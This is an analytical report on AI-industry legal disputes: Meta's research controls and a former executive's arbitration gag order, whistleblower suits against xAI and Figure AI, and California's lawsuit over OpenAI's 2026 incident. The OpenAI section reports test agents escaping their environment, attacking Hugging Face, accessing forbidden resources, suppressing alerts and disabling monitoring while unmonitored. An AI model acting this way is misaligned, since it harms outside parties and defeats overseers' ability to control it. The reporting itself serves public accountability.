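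The researchers complained mainly about restrictions on particular questions and findings. Meta's figure of 180 approved studies, about four a month, is hard to reconcile with a complete shutdown of research, but it doesn't show what lawyers removed from a study before or after approving it. Meta's use of the word "including" also makes it unclear how many of the studies dealt with young people's safety. Meta could answer the complaint better by publishing the research plans as staff first proposed them, next to the versions it approved.

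Senator Amy Klobuchar noted that both witnesses had left before Meta's current push into generative AI. She thought their testimony still raised questions about its AI products, given reports that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

### How lawyers can control research

Suppose a researcher wants to ask 14-year-olds whether adults have bothered them in a virtual room. The company tells the researcher to send the plan to a lawyer first, and to copy the lawyer into later emails about it.

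Attorney-client privilege allows a company to withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, even from a court. Companies need it so that managers who suspect a product breaks the law can ask a lawyer without creating evidence against themselves. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and an ordinary product study does not become legal advice just because a lawyer received a copy. In a lawsuit, though, the company first decides which documents are privileged. Its opponents see only a log describing the withheld documents, and must persuade a judge to examine them.

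In their letter, the senators accuse Meta of using privilege to conceal research. Lawyers for people suing over social media addiction have similarly alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", giving as an example Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The order did not find that Meta had abused privilege. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a judge had also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege in August, when she approved its $17.1 billion deal with 29 states over harm to young people.

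The lawyer may also advise on wording. If the researcher writes "we are failing to protect children", the lawyer might suggest "some participants reported unwanted contact". A dozen interviews may support only the second sentence, and an opponent could read the first aloud to a jury. Google's lawyers cited accuracy when they softened a research paper in a similar way. But an executive who sees only the milder sentence may not realise that the researcher was giving a warning.

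Finally, the lawyer may limit what the researcher asks or keeps. US law restricts collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a company may have to delete what a child tells an interviewer. Questions about suicide or eating disorders can also distress teenagers. These are good reasons for care, but a company worried only about privacy could seek the parents' consent or record the finding without identifying the child. If lawyers rejected both options, privacy would be a poor explanation for the limits.

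Limits on data collection are probably the most effective of these controls. A judge can order a company to hand over a document that it wrongly called privileged, but not data that it never collected. The company can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of the harm.

Meta had reason to fear its own research after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal findings about Instagram's effects on teenagers. Klobuchar argued that Meta had responded by setting up "plausible deniability". If she is right, the leak gave Meta a motive to do less research, although it was meant to make the company act on its findings.

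### Wynn-Williams's severance agreement

Wynn-Williams was a diplomat before she joined Facebook in 2011. She became its director of global public policy, and the company dismissed her in 2017. In *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Wynn-Williams (2026) says that two senior executives, including her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her, and that she was gathering documents for human resources when she lost her job. Meta told KQED that it had dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that an investigation had found her allegations of harassment misleading and unfounded.

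Eslinger (2026) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* that she signed a severance agreement and, according to Meta's lawyers, accepted $780,000. In return she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or its officers. The agreement allowed her to offer good-faith opinions in later jobs, provided they were not disparaging. It also sent disputes about the agreement to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces a judge.

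Wynn-Williams argues that she had no reasonable alternative to signing. Meta's position is stronger than OpenAI's was in 2024, because Meta was apparently paying her extra money, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take away shares that people had already earned.

She also says Meta later led her to believe it would not enforce the agreement. In 2018 Meta announced it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate claims of sexual harassment. In 2022 it told shareholders it did not require employees to stay silent about harassment or discrimination. Those statements might protect what she wrote about Kaplan, but they would not obviously cover the rest of her memoir, *Careless People*, which also describes Zuckerberg's alleged efforts to win favour with Chinese officials.

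### The emergency order

On 6 March 2025, just before the book came out, Meta's lawyers wrote to the publishers, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books, saying that the book might contain false statements and threatening a defamation claim. The next day Meta filed an emergency arbitration demand that relied on the non-disparagement clause instead. Under the clause, Meta needed to show only that particular statements were disparaging, not that they were false, as a defamation case would have required.

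The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March, the day the book went on sale. Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says that Meta sent notice only to an email address that it knew she no longer used, although it later delivered the order to her current address and her home in London.

Gowen issued his order on 12 March, five days after Meta's demand. It barred Wynn-Williams from disparaging Meta, from promoting the book "on a book tour or otherwise", and from publishing or distributing it further where that was in her control. It also required her to retract earlier disparaging comments, and it applied to her lawyers as well. The publishers were not bound by it, according to Law360's *ICDR emergency arbitrator enforces non-disparagement clause* (2025).

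Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Gowen found Meta was likely to win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an emergency order. The order did not discuss the book's claims, as the publisher, Flatiron, pointed out in a statement to Fortune (2025). But in Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book*, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the ruling affirmed that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published". Stone also said that Wynn-Williams had concealed the project and avoided the industry's usual fact-checking, while Flatiron said it had edited and vetted the book thoroughly.

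On 18 March, Wynn-Williams asked for the order to be lifted. Gowen himself refused the request on 31 March. By her account, he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, because nothing would stop them from repeating her allegations in public.

### Testimony and penalties

The order did not stop Wynn-Williams from testifying on 9 April 2025 to a Senate subcommittee that was examining Meta's foreign relations and what the company had told Congress about them. According to The Bookseller, she also told the senators about the gag order. She had already filed complaints with the SEC in April 2024 and the Department of Justice in March 2025.

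In the main arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, along with other damages and some of her income from the book. At that rate, 16 breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 she received. In March 2026 Meta also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of Gowen's order through public appearances in Britain. No arbitrator is known to have awarded any of these sums.

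Wynn-Williams says she told the organisers of those events beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or her book, and that at the events she spoke about subjects such as internet regulation and AI. According to her motion, Meta sent a lawyer to at least one of the events to collect evidence. A second arbitrator, whom the American Arbitration Association appointed to decide the whole case, told her in March 2026 that she could speak about her areas of expertise. In April he warned that she would break the order if she chose to appear at any event where she should know that the book was on sale and that her presence would probably help to sell it.

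Her next big engagement was a panel on technology policy at the Hay literary festival in Wales. Her lawyers asked the arbitrator how his warning would apply to it, but he declined to say. They then asked the organisers not to sell the book there. She sat on stage in silence while the other panellists spoke, and received a standing ovation. On 12 June Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that sales of the book had risen. It also asked for a list of her future appearances.

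### The case in court

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued in a federal court in California, asking it to cancel Gowen's order and halt the arbitration. She argued that the order was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has decided whether the law protects it. US courts almost never allow such orders, and under the rules in her agreement an arbitrator can grant only what a court could. She also relied on a 2022 law that lets people with sexual harassment claims refuse arbitration they had agreed to before the dispute. Meta replied that she had accepted arbitration when she took the money.

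The judge ruled against her on 4 September. According to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*, she had waived her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for more than a year before suing.

| Decision-maker | Decided | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency arbitrator, March 2025 | Meta would probably win on the contract, and Wynn-Williams must stop promoting the book in the meantime | Whether the agreement is valid, whether she broke it, and whether the book is true |
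| Second arbitrator, spring 2026 | She may speak about her expertise, but may break the order by appearing where the book is on sale | Her free-speech objection, Meta's requests for penalties, and the final result |
| Federal judge, September 2026 | She went to court too late | Whether she would have won if she had sued earlier |

The second arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, but no final decision has become public. In late November Wynn-Williams published an essay in *The Guardian* about living under the order. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her as writing that she was scared and had begun to censor herself.

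### Why arbitration was fast, and where it failed

Courts can also issue emergency orders within days, but a judge asked to ban criticism of a company has to address the constitutional rule against prior restraints. Gowen treated the matter as an ordinary contract claim and granted the ban in a six-page decision. Courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, and Wynn-Williams lost the chance to argue hers by taking part in the arbitration for too long. If she had stayed away, it could have gone on without her, as the emergency hearing did. Her safest course would have been to go to court in the spring of 2025.

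Meta got its temporary order in five days, while Wynn-Williams faced a wait of about 19 months until the scheduled full hearing. A temporary order that lasts so long has much of the effect of a final one, particularly for an author, because publicity matters most when a book is new. Unlike a judge, an arbitrator cannot jail anyone for contempt, but the possibility of owing $50,000 for a single statement is a strong reason not to make it.

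Meta argues that it was holding a senior, well-paid executive to a promise. Companies would have little reason to offer severance if people could keep the money and publish anyway. That argument is reasonable for private grievances but weaker for matters that Congress wanted to hear about, and it does not explain why she should have to avoid festivals whose bookshops stock her memoir.

The arbitration failed to suppress the book. Macmillan had never signed the severance agreement and kept selling and promoting *Careless People*, which reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Meta's effort to stop the book became part of its publicity, and Stone himself posted a link to the order on X.

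The order was much more effective against Wynn-Williams herself. She turned down a gala in her honour because the organisers planned to give every guest a copy of the book, and she says she has declined countless other invitations. Before Meta acted, she already had a finished book and a large publisher willing to defend it, which a researcher with only a technical memo and a similar severance agreement would not have.

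## xAI and Figure AI: lawsuits by staff dismissed after safety warnings

Two engineers lost their jobs within two weeks in September 2025, after each had warned that his employer's product was dangerous. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Silicon Valley start-up that builds humanoid robots. Devin Kim worked on the safety of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Both are suing their former employers and rely on California's whistleblower law, whereas in the Wynn-Williams case Meta brought the claim. Most of the public evidence in both disputes comes from the engineers' complaints, which give only their side.

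### What each side has to prove

Employers in California can dismiss most staff for any reason that isn't illegal. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code makes it illegal to punish an employee for reporting a suspected breach of the law to a regulator, a boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The report counts even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety staff. The law also protects an employee who turns out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking a federal, state or local rule.

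The employee must also show that the employer harmed them, for example by dismissing or demoting them, and, under section 1102.6, that the report was more likely than not one of the causes. The employer then has to prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. If a company dismissed an engineer partly because of their safety warnings and partly because of missed deadlines, it loses unless it proves to that standard that it would have dismissed the engineer for the missed deadlines alone.

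The law firm DDG, in an analysis of Gruendel's case, also points to a presumption of retaliation, which the employer can rebut, when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. This is generous to safety staff, because a person paid to find dangers may report one every few weeks, and almost any dismissal would then come within 90 days of a warning. In such cases timing alone is weak evidence of motive, and it is usually more useful to look at the employer's stated reasons and whether they changed.

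### Kim's warnings about Grok

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 9 June 2026, he lived in the office for four months and built the platform on which thousands of workers later produced training data. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools under Jimmy Ba, one of the company's founders.

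That month xAI released an image generator for Grok, and Kim complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources. In January 2025 Kim warned that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening the tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks had also begun to study whether Grok was politically biased and whether it treated racial groups differently.

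Ba allegedly replied to such concerns that "AI safety is useless". According to Kim, Ba also said that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. When Kim said that Grok might help someone develop anthrax, Ba allegedly indicated that this did not worry him.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. In his complaint, Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had added to counter a supposed bias in the model, and says the episode proved him right. The episode supports his general claim that xAI took too little care before releases, but it is weaker evidence for his specific warning about bias from Grok's original training, because he attributes the outburst to instructions added later.

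Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination by Grok, and Ba received a copy. The complaint does not name the racial groups involved or give any test results.

On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Musk on the project. Musk said he had asked Ba to name one rubric (a scoring guide for the model's answers) that xAI used, and Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba made Kim end the call. Hendrycks later told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and Ba kept changing his reason.

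xAI and its parent company SpaceX did not immediately answer questions about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No later reply from either company appears to have become public.

### Musk's orders and the European tests

Unusually, the complaint defends Musk. It says he expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored his directives. If so, Ba was defying the chief executive, which is different from someone with authority overriding a warning. It is also different from a warning never reaching the chief executive, since Musk had heard from Kim in person three days before the dismissal.

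The complaint's main example concerns Grok Code 1, a programming model that xAI released in August 2025. It alleges that Ba misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid tests that European Union rules required, that he indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". The complaint does not identify the rules, but it probably means the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect that same month. The complaint also does not specify what Ba misstated, whom he told, or how Musk intervened.

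There are reasons to be cautious about this picture of Musk. The complaint doesn't quote or date any order from him to test Grok. It also says he wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and cites this aim in explaining the instructions that led to the Hitler episode. On the night he was dismissed, Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back so he could continue the safety work, and got no reply. If Musk had ordered safety testing and then learned that a manager had removed one of the people doing it, he could have stepped in, though he may not have read the message or may have believed Ba's account.

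Kim's lawyers also have a tactical reason to avoid blaming Musk. Jurors who admire Musk can still side with Kim, and Musk has less reason to testify against Kim. Kim's case does not depend on whether Musk was at fault, because xAI is responsible for Ba's decision either way. Ba is not a defendant. He left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, Financial Express reported, and Kim says most of the safety team had left as well.

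### Kim's case under the retaliation test

The dismissal clearly counts as a harmful act. The first requirement, a report of suspected illegality, is harder for Kim to meet because much of what worried him may have been dangerous but legal.

Kim's lawyers cite a federal ban on distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. But that offence requires knowing that the recipient plans a violent crime, and a chatbot company seldom knows this about a user. They also cite a passage in California's Government Code on discrimination by AI systems, but the words they quote describe what "should" happen and do not oblige a company to test anything. A more promising argument is that Kim believed xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, which could breach consumer protection law. He did not have to name a statute when he complained, and the report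 he sent to the legal department suggests he saw a legal problem, though the report's exact wording could matter a lot.

The European allegation is mainly evidence of Ba's attitude to safety rules. It helps Kim's claim under Section 1102.5 less, because that section covers breaches of American law and the complaint does not say that Kim reported the matter to anyone.

California has since narrowed this gap. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff at the developers of the most powerful models if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the danger breaks no other law. The bill might have covered Kim's warnings about biological weapons, but xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before it took effect.

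Kim has better evidence that his reports contributed to the dismissal. Ba had a copy of the written report, and he acted on the first working day after the meeting with Musk. xAI could argue that Ba was angry because Kim's work had embarrassed him in front of Musk, but that might not help the company much, since the embarrassment would be hard to separate from the reporting.

If Ba did keep changing his reason, that would suggest he was hiding the real one. Hendrycks is the key witness to this, but his account is so far second-hand. He is also not neutral, because the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit he co-founded, announced Kim as its president the week before the suit.

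To defend itself, xAI would need convincing evidence, preferably from before Kim's August report, that the project was failing or that he was doing his job badly. A manager can lawfully end a safety project because the research is poor. Kim's complaint also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to prevent his equity from vesting. xAI may point to a post of 3 October 2025, reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, in which Kim cheerfully announced that September had been his last month and praised the systems his team had built. The post proves little, because people looking for work often describe a dismissal in positive terms.

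### Gruendel's warnings about the robots

In 2024 Figure AI hired Gruendel, who had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and had worked at Amazon. He sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

His complaint describes a July 2025 test of how hard a robot called Figure 02 could hit. The robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The first figure is based on a measurement and the second is his own estimate, and both depend on details such as which part of the robot hit what, and at what speed.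 Even if both are right, the risk also depends on how often the robot malfunctions and how close people stand to it.

Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) reports another allegation, that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel says staff worked near the robots without the barriers, training or reliable emergency stops they needed. According to Futurism, he also says other employees shared his worries. Figure had meanwhile put the same model to work at a BMW factory for 11 months.

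He says he took his concerns to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg.

| When | What Gruendel says he did | What he says happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Reported that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessments | The two executives approved a safety plan but said they disliked written product requirements |
| Early 2025 | Wrote a plan for making the robots safe in homes, after Adcock asked what it would take | Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version |
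| Late July 2025 | Ran the impact tests | The next day, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 raise |
| After the raise | Told Adcock the robots could cause "severe permanent injury", and told Edelberg to move staff away from them | Adcock did not answer |
| Summer 2025 | Pressed for a certified emergency stop | Figure started on this and then largely dropped it |
| 2 September 2025 | | The vice president who had praised him dismissed him |

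An engineer also removed a physical safety feature because he or she "did not like the aesthetic", according to the complaint.

### The plan that investors saw

Figure had asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who then put money into the company. He alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan the same month the funding round closed, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). The round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. Gruendel says he had told executives not to downgrade the plan and warned that doing so "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

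Companies can change their plans after raising money, and start-up investors expect some changes. The allegation would be much more serious if Figure's executives already meant to drop the safety measures when they presented them, or if they dropped them before the round closed and let investors believe the original plan still stood. To settle this, a court would need both versions of the plan, with their dates, and evidence of what the investors knew.

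Like Satrajit Chatterjee in his suit against Google, Gruendel does not have to prove fraud himself.

### Figure's two explanations

Gruendel can probably show more easily than Kim that he made a protected report. Misleading investors is illegal, and California requires employers to keep workplaces safe and have a written injury prevention programme. A safety engineer who tells his bosses that there are no formal procedures, and that a robot narrowly missed an employee, is describing a likely breach. Gruendel's warnings about future customers are less clearly about existing law, because the robots were not yet in people's homes.

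Gruendel says Figure told him at the time that it was dismissing him because of a "change in business direction". But after he sued, a spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court. Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* includes both this denial and a statement from Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, that the case would expose the danger of a "rush to market approach".

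On 29 July, five weeks before dismissing Gruendel, Figure praised his "continued growth and impact" in writing and raised his pay. The company may have had two reasons for dismissing him and given him the kinder one in person. But to meet its burden under section 1102.6, it would have to explain how his work became bad enough for dismissal so soon after the raise, ideally with records from that period.

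Figure can argue that Gruendel's raise suggests his warnings did not bother executives, because he had been warning them since his first week and they rewarded him anyway. Gruendel answers that he made his most direct written complaints after the raise and lost his job within days of making them. Figure may also quote his LinkedIn post of 30 June 2025, which praised the company's "safety-forward approach", but that post was about the robot's battery and does not contradict what he says about its punches.

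Gruendel has the stronger case on the facts each man alleges. Figure's praise for him weakens its defence, whereas Kim's case relies heavily on what Ba said in conversations and on a friendly witness. However, Figure has promised to dispute Gruendel's account, and its evidence could change this assessment.

### Trial, arbitration or settlement

Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a public ruling, a move to arbitration or a settlement by early December 2026. If they continue, the dispute over motive may well reach a jury. Sonoma County Superior Court (2026) refused in May to reject a worker's claim before trial in another section 1102.5 case, against the telephone company Pacific Bell.

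BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* suggests that a win for Kim could reinforce protection for employees who report internally instead of going to regulators or the press. That would require a court to rule on the point. If either man signed an arbitration clause, his former employer could ask to move the case to a private hearing. The 2022 law that Wynn-Williams relied on, which covers sexual harassment claims, would not help him.

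The companies could also pay for a settlement with a confidentiality clause. That might have appealed to SpaceX, because Kim filed three days before its planned sale of shares to the public. The complaints would normally stay on the public record after a settlement, but the evidence needed to check them might never be released. In Kim's case, that evidence includes his August report on Grok, any written orders from Musk, xAI's statements to European officials about Grok Code 1, and sworn testimony from Ba and Hendrycks. In Gruendel's case, it includes the impact measurements, records of near misses and the two versions of the safety plan. Families deciding whether to let a Figure robot into their home would still have only Gruendel's estimate that it can break a skull and the company's statement that his allegations are false.

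## OpenAI, 2026: warnings before the Hugging Face attack and the duties of a board

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little human direction. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. California sued OpenAI in November. Employees had warned executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether its directors heard any of the warnings before the attack.

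### The employees' emails

The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that staff were not adequately monitoring the company's newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

If this account is right, the executives overrode a written warning and gave the release schedule as their reason. The evidence for the exchange is fairly good, because the newspaper saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on employees who spoke anonymously. The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, did not name the executives or quote the emails, so readers cannot tell how specific the warnings were. The emails may have been routine requests for more monitoring, or they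 may have said that nobody was watching the hacking tests, a fault that OpenAI later admitted.

The employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. Altman decides on releases under OpenAI's safety framework, but he may have known little about how staff secured the tests of unreleased models.

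OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting safety issues, and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. Some of those researchers disagree. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the firm had gone to such lengths. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose users' private chats. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. That delay is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's claim of immediate action, though neither episode shows how executives treated the earlier emails.

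### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research released their own inquiry. OpenAI's report describes several occasions when the company's staff saw that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Tests and training continued |
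| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that an unauthorised user had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that it had suffered a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
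| 19 July | A new alert about suspicious activity | Began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

OpenAI missed three chances to prevent its agents from breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

The employees' emails reached executives, but these signals probably stopped at a different level. On 27 June, on-call staff advised against stopping the test. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. In partial defence of the on-call staff, agents were supposed to hack in this test, so aggressive behaviour could have looked like the test working as planned. That defence is weaker for 5 July, when responders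 found that someone or something had taken over a system outside the test.

OpenAI described its own fault in two slightly different ways on the same day. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A shorter document, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that they "should have", which is an admission that OpenAI fell short and not only that a faster response was possible. It also said that weaknesses in how staff responded to early warnings and passed them on had contributed to the attack.

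The company's findings support the employees' main worry. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before July it ran this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too generous because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Still, the employees had wanted better monitoring, and OpenAI already had much of the technology for it.

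Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Its published outline of these changes does not cover when anyone must tell the directors.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety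 Failures*.

Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Removing safeguards is a normal part of such tests, so California's better argument is that OpenAI ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The employees' emails could help the state prove that executives knew this, if it obtains them and they are specific enough.

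The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments. OpenAI's admission that its monitoring software was not running on these tests supports this claim. But the state will need to identify specific statements, because a general promise to monitor models is not necessarily a promise to monitor every test. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

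California alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That is more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the state has reported the admission accurately, it is strong evidence, but its importance depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control. The total could include anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a hospital.

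Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. California points to a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. That happened before the Hugging Face attack, so it would have been another early warning if OpenAI knew about it at the time.

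Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief investigators while withholding the internal documents they want. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

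Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. Pusateri's objection is fair if California is treating the problem as unique to OpenAI, but it is not a defense against the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count differently. The orders could matter much more than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and that the lawsuit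 could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could prevent that account from emerging.

### What company law asks of directors

California is suing two organisations, not their directors. Delaware law governs the separate question of whether the directors failed in their own duties.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware's courts presume that directors who made a decision had informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts this presumption, for instance by proving a conflict of interest, a judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. In the hypothetical water-plant case, the rule would probably protect directors who read the tester's memo, questioned the executives and still approved the launch, even if someone later used the model to attack a plant.

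It gives less protection to directors who never made a decision because nobody told them one was needed. For those cases the courts developed a duty of oversight, which goes back to a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting important information to them, including breaches of the law. Directors can breach this duty by making no real effort to set up such a system, or by deliberately ignoring its warnings.

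In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court considered a shareholder lawsuit over Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that managers had received repeated reports of hygiene problems but that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about them. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed directors on operations in general. The court let the lawsuit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream maker and that the directors themselves therefore had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it.

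In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that employees had no internal channel for taking safety concerns to the directors, and that the board had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The judge refused to dismiss the main claims against the directors, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Neither ruling established what the directors had done.

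Most such lawsuits fail. The Caremark ruling called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and carelessness is not enough. Directors who set up even a poor reporting system therefore usually have a good defence against the charge that they had none. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they also generally have to persuade a judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. They must do this before they can question witnesses, often with little more evidence than board minutes and similar records.

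A nonprofit has no shareholders to bring such a case. State attorneys general supervise charities instead, and could act if they thought OpenAI's directors had neglected its mission.

### The committee's powers on paper

OpenAI's directors have more explicit duties on safety than Blue Bell's or Boeing's had. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. Several of these, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), concern the Safety and Security Committee.

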